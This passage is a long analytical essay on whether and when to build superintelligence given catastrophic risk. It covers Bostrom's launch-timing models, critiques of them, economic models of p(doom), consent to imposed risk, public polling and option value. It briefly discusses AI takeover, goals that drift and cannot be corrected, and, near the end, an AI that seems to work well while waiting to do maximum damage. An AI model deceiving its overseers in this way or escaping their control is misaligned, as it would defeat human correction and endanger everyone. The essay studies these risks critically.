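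Extra years may also be worth less to someone who already has many. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. Applying a health economics estimate of how fast the value of extra years declines lowers the limit only from 97% to 93%. Someone who thinks that years after about 70 add almost no value would reach a very different answer, because the average person already expects to live that long. For her, the case for launching would depend almost entirely on whether it improved people's lives.

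Bostrom rejects this view, which he calls the "full cup". He thinks it seems plausible because old age now tends to bring illness, loneliness and pain, which a successful launch might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. Patients that old value staying alive, but the study can't show how they would value a thousand more years.

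### How long to wait

People could also delay building superintelligence. Even Yudkowsky and Soares, as Bostrom reads them, seem to favour building it eventually, after a very long delay. So his next model lets people wait for safety research. Each year of research cuts the remaining risk of catastrophe by the same fraction g. If g is 10%, a risk of 50% falls to 45% after one year and 40.5% after two. During the wait, people continue to die at the yearly rate m₀.

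If the launch happens after t years, and p(t) is the risk of catastrophe at that time, the average number of years people have left is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p(t))/m₁

The first part counts the years people live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living to see the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. A longer wait makes success more likely but leaves fewer people alive to enjoy it. The average is highest if people launch when the risk has fallen to

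p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

where r = −ln(1 − g) is the continuous rate at which the risk falls. The table applies this rule, still assuming 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it.

| Yearly cut in the remaining risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if the risk is now 50% | Wait if the risk is now 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years | none |
| 20% | 10% | 7.3 years | about 5 weeks |
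| 50% | 3% | 3.9 years | 1.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.7 years | 1 year |

When the starting risk is 50%, the longest waits in the table occur at a moderate rate of progress, because waiting gains little if research is very slow, and very fast research soon lowers the risk enough. The highest acceptable risk also varies from 69% to 1%, even though the value people place on their lives stays the same. On these assumptions, a 10% risk is too high for someone who thinks safety research will halve the danger every year, but acceptable for someone who thinks it will cut the danger by a tenth every year.

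The best launch date may differ from person to person. If research cuts the risk by a fifth each year, then by the same rule someone who expects to live 8 more years should want to launch when the risk falls to about 36%, while someone who expects to live 60 more years should wait until it falls to about 7%. Bostrom also concludes, more generally, that the old, the sick and the poor should usually prefer an earlier launch than people who are healthy and comfortable.

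He also expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers first have a system capable enough to launch, because researchers could then study that system and use it to help them. He therefore favours moving quickly until such a system exists, then often pausing for some months or a few years before releasing it widely. He warns that a badly planned pause could do harm, for example by driving development underground or into military programmes, or by becoming permanent. He also says that his models do not on their own support any particular policy.

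Häggström points out in *Full speed ahead!* that some of Bostrom's calculations favour an immediate launch even at a 95% risk of disaster. In the basic timing model, this happens only if safety research makes almost no progress, because waiting then gains nothing and the choice is again between launching now and never launching. This is an extreme case, but a critic can fairly ask whether a method that favours launching in it has left something out.

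### Whether only living people count

Bostrom considers only the interests of people already alive and leaves future generations for later work. This choice greatly affects the answer. In a 2003 paper, he argued that if future people count too, even a very long delay can be worthwhile to make extinction less likely.

For someone who cares only about whether humanity survives, the danger in waiting is that something else destroys humanity first. Suppose the chance of that is one in 1,000 a year, and a successful launch would remove it. If research cuts the risk from AI by a fifth each year, she should wait until the risk from AI falls to about 0.45%. If it starts at 10%, that takes 14 years. At current rates, more than 800 million people would die in that time, and a successful early launch might have saved many of them.

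*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the danger of launching with the other dangers that build up during a delay. Binder was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. In the example above, a limit of about 3% would be right if research cut the risk by only 3% a year. Binder also warns that selfish developers who value their own survival should accept larger risks, so spreading safety techniques may not always make extinction less likely. For example, if a company would launch at a 10% risk but not at 30%, a technique that cuts the risk from 30% to 9% would lead it to launch, and everyone would face a 9% risk instead of none.

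Most people probably care about both themselves and future generations. One critic suggested asking how long people would wait if they would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for later generations. If the risk starts at 10% and falls by a fifth each year, they would wait about eight years, by which time the risk would be 1.7%. Even a modest concern for future people therefore lengthens the wait considerably.

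Häggström has two further complaints about the values in Bostrom's model. It measures how long and how well people live, and mostly ignores what they want. He cares about future generations, for example, and nothing in the calculation reflects this. He also thinks that if you asked an average person what chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 she would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, her answer would not be 95%, 20% or even 1%. To launch anyway, on the ground that people misunderstand their own interests, would be paternalism of a kind he rejects. (He also objects that Bostrom says nothing about asking people's permission.)

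Häggström is guessing what people would answer. Someone might also refuse because she doesn't believe she would get the 1,000 years, and then we would learn little from her answer about the risk she would take if she did. But his general complaint is strong. A patient may refuse an operation that would lengthen her expected life, perhaps because she wants to be certain of seeing her daughter's wedding, and a good surgeon wouldn't tell her she had miscalculated.

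Several people made similar objections when Bostrom posted the paper online. He answered that looking only at existing people was one part of a more complicated ethical view, worth examining separately, and not the view he would endorse overall. He agreed that people want their children to have happy lives, but noted that they also want their parents to live, which favours an earlier launch. This is a reasonable answer about families, but no similar wish offsets the wish for humanity to continue.

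Another objection is that the simple model compares only averages. Bostrom notes that his probability of catastrophe could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The model therefore also favours killing 97% of people for certain if the remaining 3% would live 1,400 more years, since people would then have 42 more years on average instead of 40. Almost everyone would find that appalling. Bostrom replied that the simple model only calculates life expectancy and was never meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. The critic answered that his later models have the same problem at lower risks, because they would treat a 10% chance that everyone dies and the certain death of a tenth of humanity as almost the same.

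A supporter of the gamble can reply that it gives everyone the same chance, whereas the certain deaths would sacrifice some people for others. Keeney's work on sharing risk shows that many people care about this difference. But a supporter who makes this reply admits that average length of life doesn't settle what is right, and so has to explain why fairness between people should count when the survival of humanity doesn't.

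Critics also thought the models left out some possible outcomes. A superintelligence might leave people alive in conditions worse than death, which would lower the break-even probability. Medicine might also lengthen lives without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that such progress would justify a longer wait. He writes that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching, since most people alive now could still expect to see the launch.

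### Whether greater wealth can justify the risk

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asked how long a planner trying to maximize everyone's total welfare should run an AI system that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. Bostrom reports that the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

Suppose Anna and Beth each value a year of life at today's income at 6 units, and extinction at 0. Anna gains 0.7 units every time her income doubles. Beth gains 0.5 units from the first doubling, 0.25 from the second, 0.125 from the third and so on, so no amount of money can add more than 1 unit. The table gives the largest one-off risk of extinction that each would accept for a permanent rise in income.

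| Rise in income | Anna's limit | Beth's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 16 times | 32% | 14% |
| About 1,000 times | 54% | 14% |
| About 1 million times | 70% | 14% |

With enough growth, Anna would accept any risk short of certain extinction. Beth would never accept more than one in seven, even for infinite wealth, because she can't gain more than 1 unit and could lose 6. In economic terms, Anna's utility is unbounded and Beth's is bounded. In the standard utility function, the value of extra consumption has an upper limit only if the coefficient of risk aversion is higher than 1.

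Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a similar framework to ask how much risk of extinction a benevolent planner would tolerate in exchange for faster growth. They break the risk into four probabilities: that AI able to do every economically valuable task better than humans arrives (p₁), that it then takes over the most important decisions (p₂), that its goals are wrong from the start (p₃), and that goals which were right at first later go wrong and can't be corrected (p₄). The probability of doom is then

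p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If each of the four is 50%, the result is about 19%.

In their model, only an AI takeover can bring explosive growth, because human decision-makers would otherwise slow the economy down. Consumption might then grow at roughly the pace of computing power, which has historically grown 20% to 30% a year. At 25%, consumption would double about every three years and reach 1,000 times its starting level after 31 years. But the planner can't have this growth without the risk that comes with a takeover.

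Growiec and Prettner find that, at a level of risk aversion they consider realistic, the planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction. If no amount of spending could eliminate the risk, she might prefer not to develop the technology. This result reverses only if utility is unbounded, because the enormous gains from growth can then outweigh the loss of humanity's future. Even then, she would pay a large amount to lower the risk. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety.

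Growiec and Prettner reach a much more cautious conclusion than Bostrom largely because their planner adds up the value of consumption over time for as long as humanity survives, and they leave out extinction from causes other than AI. Without AI, humanity carries on in their model. In Bostrom's model, people now alive would die in about 40 years on average without AI, so they have much to lose by refusing it even if they don't care about getting richer.

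Bostrom reports that Jones's planner would tolerate much more risk if AI reduced deaths from other causes as well as speeding up growth. This fits with Robert Hall and Jones's earlier argument that as people get richer, more consumption adds less and less to their lives while extra years of life stay valuable. Beth might refuse a 15% risk for unlimited money but accept it for a cure for ageing. Bostrom allows for the declining value of extra years with a risk aversion of 0.26, which is below 1 and so sets no upper limit on what a longer life can be worth.

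Someone who refuses a large risk from AI for the sake of economic growth and accepts the same risk for longer lives is not necessarily inconsistent. But she has to say whether extra years of life, like extra money, eventually add little. If they do, there is an upper limit on the risk she should accept, however long AI could make people live.

### Aaronson's 2 percent

Some people would take a risk with AI for the sake of knowledge. In *Should GPT exist?* (February 2023), Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, as far as they have answers. Aaronson, who was then working on AI safety at OpenAI, confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02". His definition is narrower than Häggström's because it specifies the benefit for which the risk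 is taken.

By the break-even formula, a limit of 2% means that for Aaronson, extinction would be 49 times as bad as learning all the answers would be good. The limit applies to that benefit, not to AI in general. Without being inconsistent, he might accept a higher risk from an AI system that also cured cancer, or only a lower risk from one that answered just a few of the questions.

He wanted the technology to continue mainly out of curiosity and wonder, and looked forward to what later models might prove in mathematics or explain in physics. He also compared campaigners against AI with the activists who opposed nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s, who he thinks helped cause the climate crisis by making the world burn more fossil fuel. Nuclear power is a good example of refusal doing harm, and the death rates from coal support it. But no reactor accident could have killed everyone, and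 the harm from refusing AI depends on benefits that it might never bring, whereas coal's deaths could be measured.

A reader told Aaronson that he was inconsistent, because nobody could reasonably put the chance that AI would doom humanity below about 30%, far above his limit of 2%. He would be inconsistent only if he shared the reader's estimate. In a later post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he explained that 2% was the risk he would tolerate, not the risk he expected. When asked for an estimate, he also gave about 2%, as the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction.

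His estimate thus equals his limit, so if knowledge were the only benefit, it would at best only just justify the risk for him. But he also thought AI was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity as to destroy it. Even before AI, he had put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century, from nuclear war, climate change or something else, at well over 2%. He concluded that research should continue "with extreme caution". Someone who shared his 2% limit but thought AI was much more likely to destroy humanity than to save it should conclude that research ought to stop.

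## Consent to a risk and the imposing of risk on others

Aaronson would accept a 2% risk of an AI catastrophe, but the catastrophe would also kill people whose limit is lower and people who want nothing that AI offers. The plane argument obscures this problem, because a passenger can decline to board.

### Passengers and people under the flight path

Harris, Raskin and Harari moved from a chosen risk to an imposed one. They asked readers whether they would board a plane that might crash, then described companies racing to put all of humanity on it.

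A closer comparison would be a woman who lives under the flight path of the plane with a 10% chance of crashing. She can object to the flight even if every passenger knows and accepts the odds, and even if she takes large risks herself. A mountaineer who accepts a 10% chance of dying on a peak is consistent if she won't let her neighbour store explosives that are just as likely to kill her.

A passenger refuses the flight out of prudence, whereas people object to an imposed risk because somebody else is making the decision. Many people hold imposed risks to a stricter standard than risks they choose, as Starr thought his accident statistics showed. If they are right, the case against AI at a 10% risk is stronger than the plane argument makes it look, but the passenger's refusal doesn't show that imposed risks deserve a stricter standard.

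Häggström's 2025 paper begins with a taxi approaching a bridge that has started to lift for a ship. The driver asks the family in the back whether to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. They decline. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5 and had asked few or none of the other eight billion people whose lives he might be risking.

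### Whether every imposed risk is wrong

Hansson pointed out that a rule against exposing anyone to any risk of death without their consent would forbid driving. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of violating someone's rights must be before imposing that chance stops being a violation. Judith Jarvis Thomson took up the problem in the 1980s, and in *The Realm of Rights* (1990) she denied that a right not to suffer some harm includes a right not to be exposed to any risk of it.

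Small risks add up, so forbidding only those above some probability would not limit the total risk that others impose on a person. If each of 50,000 drivers in a town raises a pedestrian's yearly chance of death by one in a billion, no driver comes near any plausible limit, but together they raise her chance by one in 20,000.

A developer who thinks the risk from AI is tiny can compare it to driving and the other small dangers that people impose on each other. That comparison doesn't help a developer who accepts the 10% figure, because nobody proposes a rule that would let one person expose another to a one in ten chance of death for ordinary reasons.

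### A fair exchange of risks

In *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), Hansson argues that a person has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that this right can be overridden if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Two neighbours who drive to work put each other in slight danger, but both benefit from being able to drive. A blind man who cannot drive imposes no such risk on them, so he has to benefit in another way, perhaps because ambulances and deliveries reach him by road. If he benefits too little, the drivers could make the system fairer by paying for safer crossings.

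Hansson's test differs from adding up benefits and harms. A factory might enrich a city of a million people and poison the air on one street. The benefits could easily outweigh the harms in total, but the people on that street breathe the smoke and gain little, so the test would count against the factory.

Advanced AI is hard to fit into such an exchange. By pessimists' estimates, OpenAI's staff impose a far greater risk on a farmer with no internet connection than he imposes on them. The exchange could be fair only if AI brought him a large benefit, such as cheap medicines for the diseases his family catches. A company can't simply assume that he will get them. It also can't promise to compensate him if AI causes extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or be paid.

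### Gambles that each person could accept

In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), Johann Frick starts from contractualism, the theory associated with T. M. Scanlon, on which an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. He argues that we should judge a risky policy by each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be unlucky.

Frick's main case concerns a million children who will all die of a virus unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would certainly save every child but leave each with a paralysed leg. Another would give each child 999 chances in 1,000 of full health and one chance in 1,000 of dying, so about 1,000 children would probably die. The parents of each dead child could say afterwards that a paralysed leg would have been far better. Frick thinks using the second vaccine is still justified, because beforehand it is the better gamble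 for every child.

The answer changes if the doctors already know which 1,000 children would die, because the gamble is then plainly bad for those children. Critics find it odd that whether the same number of deaths is permissible can depend on what the doctors know. Frick's defenders can reply that the doctors owe each child a justification, and that in the original case they have one for every child.

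Most people have no fatal virus, so the gamble on AI would be good for some and bad for others. Suppose (with invented numbers) that launching an AI system carries a 10% chance of killing everyone at once and otherwise gives everyone five more years of life. On average, a man with 9 years left gains 3.6 years, while a girl with 60 years left loses 1.5.

If each person must find the gamble worth taking, the girl's position rules it out. But contractualists usually compare complaints, and the man can say that he would lose more if the launch were stopped than she would if it went ahead. Whether his complaint counts as much as hers depends on whether losing a chance of a benefit is as bad as being put in danger.

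Frick's test also treats separate deaths and simultaneous ones alike. If the second vaccine instead had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fault that would kill all million children, each child's prospects would be the same as before. Someone who thinks the loss of a whole generation, or human extinction, is worse than the sum of the individual deaths needs a further principle to justify that view.

### Asking everyone

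Doctors avoid imposing risks on patients by asking for their consent. A surgeon explains the operation, and the patient may refuse it. Häggström considers whether AI companies could seek consent from society in the same way. He thinks the closest case philosophers have discussed is perhaps geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, because it could also affect almost everyone.

He takes the main obstacle from Hansson. If every exposed person may veto a project, no project that affects many people will go ahead. Even if 99.9% of humanity agreed to building superintelligence, eight million people would refuse. If a project can go ahead over some people's objections, Hansson would not call this informed consent, because those people cannot opt out.

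Häggström therefore gives up on individual consent and asks for collective consent instead. In his 2025 paper he wants democratic elections in which campaigns centre on AI risk and voters understand the subject, and he says that neither condition holds. He adds that the companies would need such consent even if extinction were not at stake, since their plans would transform working life and the rest of society. In *Full speed ahead!*, he asks for agreement from a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom, whose silence on the matter Häggström criticised, has said in discussion that one can work out what different choices would mean for people without deciding who ought to choose. That is a fair defence of the calculations, but it does not answer Häggström's question.

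Majority consent has weaknesses too. If 60% of the world voted for the gamble, 3.2 billion people would face it against their will. The majority might also be the people with the most to gain. On Bostrom's figures, people with few years left should want an earlier launch than the young, so an old electorate could vote for a risk even though most of the years of life at stake belong to younger people. And an election in one country can't establish consent in the others. Americans are about 4% of the people an American company would put at risk.

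Still, a vote would give the people exposed to the risk some power over the decision, which they lack when a company's managers decide alone. It would also force those who want the technology to explain what everyone else would get from it.

### What aviation and nuclear licensing obtain

Neither industry obtains the consent of everyone it puts at risk. Passengers agree by buying a ticket, but people on the ground don't. In 1946 the US Supreme Court decided the case of Thomas Causby, a North Carolina chicken farmer whose land was next to an airfield used by military aircraft. Planes passed so low that about 150 of his chickens flew into the walls in fright and died, and he gave up the business. The Court rejected the idea that landowners own all the airspace above their land, because anyone along a route could then sue an airline for trespass. But it held that the government owed Causby compensation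 for flights low and frequent enough to spoil the use of his land.

People who live near a proposed American reactor can ask for a hearing before the NRC grants a licence, but they cannot veto the reactor. Reactor owners must contribute to a fund for accident victims. When Nevada's governor formally objected in 2002 to a nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain, Congress overrode him. Britain's public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor ran for more than two years. HSE wrote its document on tolerable risk because the inquiry's inspector had recommended that it publish its limits and invite comment.

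Sweden goes further and normally lets a municipality refuse a nuclear facility. In 2020, the council of Östhammar voted to accept a store for spent reactor fuel. This comes closer to consent than American practice does, but residents who opposed the store are still exposed to its risk, as are people downwind in the next municipality.

These arrangements provide a decision by a public body that can refuse, a chance for the people exposed to object, a limit on each person's risk, and payment for some of those who lose out. An AI regulator could provide the first three. At present the United States relies largely on the companies to regulate themselves. President Trump said in September 2026 that technology leaders had signed a "constitution" to police themselves, according to *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, an ABC News report carried by The Pulse of NH.

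### Public support and the polls

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was both broad scientific consensus that the work would be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in". The Center for AI Safety counted over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates and political figures from left and right.

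The second condition requires public support even if scientists are satisfied. The statement doesn't define "strong" support or specify which public has to give it. A signatory could mean 51% of Americans or four-fifths of the world's population.

Pollsters have at least asked Americans for their views on AI. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) presents the institute's own survey, and Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* gives the survey's figures on whether to build superhuman AI at all. (The institute funds Transformer's publisher.) Three more polls followed within about a week of each other in September 2026, after Coxon's resignation. TheBlaze's *Poll* (2026) reports a Public First poll for Politico, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026)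 presents the network's own, and The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* covers one by Reuters and Ipsos.

| Poll | Dates | US adults | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 29 September to 5 October 2025 | 2,000 | Whether to develop superhuman AI | 30% never; 34% only once someone has confirmed that it is safe and controllable |
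| Politico, in TheBlaze | 13 to 15 September 2026 | 2,064 | Whether to pause AI development to reduce the risks | 48% pause; 31% continue; 22% don't know |
| CBS News | 16 to 18 September 2026 | 2,051 | How AI development should proceed | Slow it, but don't stop it |
| Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times | four days to 20 September 2026 | 1,277 | Whether slowing AI development would be good or bad | 55% good; 13% bad |

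Public support depends on how a proposal is worded. A pause gets less support than a slowdown, and "not until it is safe" gets some support from people who might oppose a pause today. The AI Policy Institute (2026), a polling organisation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 and found that a majority preferred measures aimed at safe deployment to either an outright ban or no rules.

Answers about extinction vary even more. In the ABC News poll reported in The Pulse of NH, 33% saw a high risk that the growth of AI would lead to human extinction. In Politico's poll, 63% thought the risk of AI destroying humanity was at least moderate. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% concerned about a possible threat to human survival. These results are compatible, since a person can be concerned about a danger she thinks is small, but a campaigner could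 cite whichever number suits her.

None of these questions covers what chance of catastrophe people would accept, or for which benefits, so none gives a public equivalent of Aaronson's 2%. But the answers are evidence against any claim that Americans have already agreed to the risk. In the 2025 survey, 64% of respondents said that superhuman AI should never be built, or not until it is proven safe.

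Using AI doesn't imply consent to its risks. In the ABC News poll, 50% said AI was good for them personally, and 42% said it was good for society. Someone who thinks AI is good for her but not for society may like her own chatbot and still object to what the companies are building.

### Altman's "bad things"

In an October 2026 interview for the first edition of Decoded, Politico's technology newsletter and podcast, Altman was asked how OpenAI differed from Anthropic. He said that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". He also mentioned people "having the agency", by which he seems to have meant that ordinary people should control the technology themselves.

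Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*, reports that Altman would not give up the benefits of AI for a promise of no hacks, scams or misuse. He would not accept the gravest dangers, such as AI escaping human control. Altman objected mainly to the idea that one laboratory should hold the technology and hand out its benefits, which he called "a completely unacceptable trade-off". Anthropic replied that the rules it proposes apply only to the most advanced models.

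So some of Altman's critics were wrong to answer as if he were defending a 10% chance of extinction. Senator Bernie Sanders, quoted in Cybernews' *Planes crashing, Teslas killing pedestrians*, asked which bad things he meant and offered a list that ran from the loss of tens of millions of jobs to "mass extinction", which Altman had ruled out. The pollster Adam Carlson said in Common Dreams' *'Freaking Insane'* (2026) that it sounds insane to talk about accepting bad things without specifying them. That is a better complaint, because people cannot consent to a harm that has not been named.

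JB Pritzker, the governor of Illinois, objected that Altman should not be the one deciding which bad things humanity has to accept. This objection would stand even if Altman had the right answer, just as a surgeon who correctly judges that an operation is worth the risk still needs the patient's consent.

Altman's appeal to agency has some force for people who use AI. An adult who takes a chatbot's advice about her savings has chosen to, much as a motorcyclist chooses to ride. But a pensioner who has never used AI and loses her savings to a scam written with it has made no such choice. On Hansson's test, she has a claim to protection from the system that exposed her, and perhaps to compensation from those who profit by it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on AI's future* quotes Altman predicting that people will do "orders of magnitude" more good than bad, but that prediction is about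 the total and could be true even if she gets none of the good.

Altman's critics also accept many imposed harms, such as road deaths, so the disagreement is over who sets the terms.

### Risks imposed by refusing

People who would ban advanced AI also make a decision for others. Suppose a woman has a disease that ordinary medicine won't cure in time, but an AI system would have produced a treatment. A ban would leave her to die without anyone asking her permission. Supporters of AI can therefore use the consent argument against a ban, and Bostrom's comparison with surgery gives them a reason to.

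A ban on AI development that keeps a patient from getting a new drug needs a justification, even though it is the disease that kills her. Most people think it is worse to put someone in danger than to fail to rescue her, and no developer owes her a new drug. But the ban also stops people who want to rescue her. Similarly, a coastguard who orders a lifeboat back to harbour because its wake might swamp other boats prevents a rescue that the crew wanted to make. He may be right to do so, but he has to justify it, and his justification has to include how great the danger to the other boats was.

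Unanimous consent can't be the test. If building superintelligence and stopping others from building it both require everyone's agreement, then both are forbidden, but one of them will happen anyway. We therefore have to compare how each choice affects the people who didn't agree to it.

That comparison doesn't make the two sides equal. The woman's loss from a ban depends on the chance that the system would have produced her cure, and she would also bear the risk of launching it. A ban can also be narrower than her complaint suggests. The ban proposed in the 2025 statement would cover only superintelligence, so researchers could still use other AI systems to look for drugs.

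Nozick's treatment of risk suggests what people who impose a ban might owe those it disadvantages. He argues that others may forbid an epileptic to drive because he might have a seizure at the wheel, but that they must compensate him for the disadvantage, for instance by helping to pay for taxis. On the same principle, a government that stopped superintelligence to protect the healthy majority could owe the sick more funding for ordinary medical research.

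## Irreversible losses and the value of waiting

A government that stops an AI project by mistake can change its mind later, although some people may have died because of the delay. If it lets a company launch a system that kills everyone, nobody will be left to correct the mistake. Many people think this difference justifies waiting. Economists have worked out when it does, starting with decisions about land.

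### What waiting is worth

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a piece of land or preserve it. Nobody can bring back an old forest after clearing it for farming. An owner who keeps the forest this year can still clear it next year, when she may know more about what it is worth. Economists call the benefit of keeping such a choice open option value. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, uses an older name for this benefit and defines it as the value of the information someone gains by delaying an irreversible decision.

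Suppose a project will gain 100 units if it is safe, but there is a 10% chance that it is unsafe, in which case going ahead would permanently lose 1,000 units. The expected value of going ahead now is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000, or −10. The 10% risk is above the break-even probability of 100/1,100, or about 9%, so the owner should refuse if she has to decide today.

Now suppose she can find out within a year whether the project is safe, and that the delay reduces the gain by a tenth. Nine times in ten she learns that it is safe, goes ahead and gains 90. Otherwise she drops it. Waiting therefore has an expected value of 0.9 × 90, or 81.

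| | Go ahead now | Wait, find out, then decide | Wait, learn nothing, then go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure costs 1,000 for good | −10 | 81 | −19 |
| Failure costs 50 to repair | 85 | 81 | 76 |

If she can repair a failure for 50, she should go ahead now, because she would lose more from a year's delay than from the occasional repair. If waiting would teach her nothing, she has no reason to wait in either case, and when the loss is permanent she should refuse on the first day, which is worth 0.

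The owner doesn't need to dislike risk to prefer waiting, since these figures are all averages. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, makes this point about the original model and shows that that model is formally the same as Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's model of a firm deciding whether to build a factory before it knows what price its product will fetch. In both models, waiting is valuable only because the decision maker learns something in the meantime.

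The possibility of a permanent loss is not always a reason to wait. With a 10% risk of a permanent loss of 60, going ahead now is worth 84, which is more than waiting is worth. At that risk, waiting is better only if the loss is more than 90. If the loss is 1,000, waiting is better only if the risk is above about 1%. Arrow and Fisher themselves said that an irreversible action may still be worth taking, and Fisher and Hanemann (1985) repeat the point in *Quasi-Option Value* in reply to a critic who had misread Arrow and Fisher.

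A person can therefore consistently advise a software company to release an app that has a 10% chance of failing and fix it if it fails, while advising an AI company to hold back a system that has a 10% chance of killing everyone. She would be inconsistent if she wanted to delay every new technology because of its "irreversible risks" without asking how large the loss would be or what she expected to learn by waiting.

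There is little evidence on how much option value matters in practice. The OECD chapter describes a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests, which found that option value justified keeping somewhat more forest but mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as what the forest is worth to the rest of the world. In a survey about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, people would pay much less for an improvement now if they could learn more about its value by waiting a year. The difference was more than 75% of what they would pay on average, but only 158 people took part.

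### Whether waiting teaches anything

Some facts can be learned only by going ahead with a project. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the California coast, where a company has to drill exploratory wells to find out how much there is. They accept that this strengthens the case for some development. But they think uncertainty about environmental damage is usually different, because biologists can study the plants in a forest without clearing it.

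Researchers disagree about which description fits AI. Much safety research can go ahead on existing systems while companies hold back stronger ones. But if the important discoveries require the stronger system, as Bostrom expects, researchers would learn less from a pause before anyone builds it than from a pause afterwards.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a firm that learns both by scaling up a technology and by letting time pass. It can't reverse the scaling, and waiting delays the benefits. The firm also cares less about harm than the public does, or gains more if things go well, and it may know things that the regulator doesn't.

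They show that the regulator's best protection against the worst case is a speed limit, a cap on how far the firm may scale up in each period, which she revises as evidence comes in. The public then does at least as well on average as if the regulator had controlled the technology herself, whatever the firm knows. If the firm goes slower than the limit, it does so to keep its own options open, and the public benefits from that too. The passenger in the plane argument has no such option, because she can only board or stay behind.

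A pause also has to produce protection fast enough. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) works through a scenario based on judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The scenario runs from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that surpasses top experts at nearly everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that people lose control of AI for good.

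In Gan's scenario, keeping the danger close to 1% a month would require safety research to cut the final model's danger by a factor of about 57. That would take about 17 months even if the company's computers did nothing else. A rival would need about a year to catch up, so the company can take at most 30 months in all. If research were half as productive as Gan assumes, the same cut would take about 34 months, too long for the company to meet the limit and stay ahead.

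Gan proposes that the company do only safety research at first and then follow its original development schedule. This is feasible because its computing power quadruples every year. If it starts a year late, it can match its original pace with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use the rest for safety. Even when safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service. These figures illustrate the trade-off, but a regulator can't use them to predict what a real pause would achieve, because nobody has measured how much a month of research improves safety.

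Waiting can also do harm. Gan separates the danger of building a stronger model from the danger of using an existing one, which builds up every month. A slower schedule without extra safety research leaves people exposed to each model for longer, so the total risk rises.

### The lesson of nuclear power

Supporters of AI also appeal to what we might learn by waiting, but they want to wait before restricting it. Aaronson blames anti-nuclear activists for the world's dependence on fossil fuels, and recalls that they felt absolutely sure they were right. But he allows that global warming might turn out to prevent an ice age, in which case the activists would have saved civilisation. This possibility makes him distrust any detailed story about AI's future, good or bad, and he concludes that we should "hold our fire" until we know more.

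The evidence on nuclear power supports part of this, since coal has killed far more people per unit of electricity. But Aaronson's advice to hold off assumes that people could still act on what they learn. He wrote in February 2023 that, as far as he knew, ChatGPT had killed nobody, and asked why fear should outweigh curiosity before the harm reached even a tiny fraction of what we accept from cars. This standard is reasonable for harms that appear gradually and that people can repair, but it fails for a system that does no harm until nobody can stop it. Growiec and Prettner expect an AI takeover to be irreversible, and accept the argument that developers would have to get the system's goals right on the first critical try.

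Restrictions can also be hard to undo. Aaronson points out that banning a technology many people want requires government force, as in the War on Drugs, with its huge system of surveillance and prisons. The OECD chapter describes a similar problem with climate change, where delaying action avoids unrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming. Someone who opposes an AI system because its effects are permanent should therefore ask whether the effects of stopping it are permanent too.

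Scott Alexander replied to Aaronson in *Kelly Bets on Civilization* (2023), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He agrees about nuclear power and adds other cases, such as research ethics committees whose delays have killed far more people than the abuses they were meant to prevent. But he doesn't think this record justifies approving every new technology. In his example, Osama bin Laden opens a supervirus laboratory and complains that past fears of technology were exaggerated. People could still object because of who bin Laden is and how dangerous superviruses are.

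Alexander also thinks that AI could fail in a way that other technologies don't, by seeming to work well while it waits for a chance to do the most damage. He thinks a faulty AI that exploded would be no worse than a faulty aeroplane. If he is right about the hidden kind of failure, years of safe use would teach people little about the danger.

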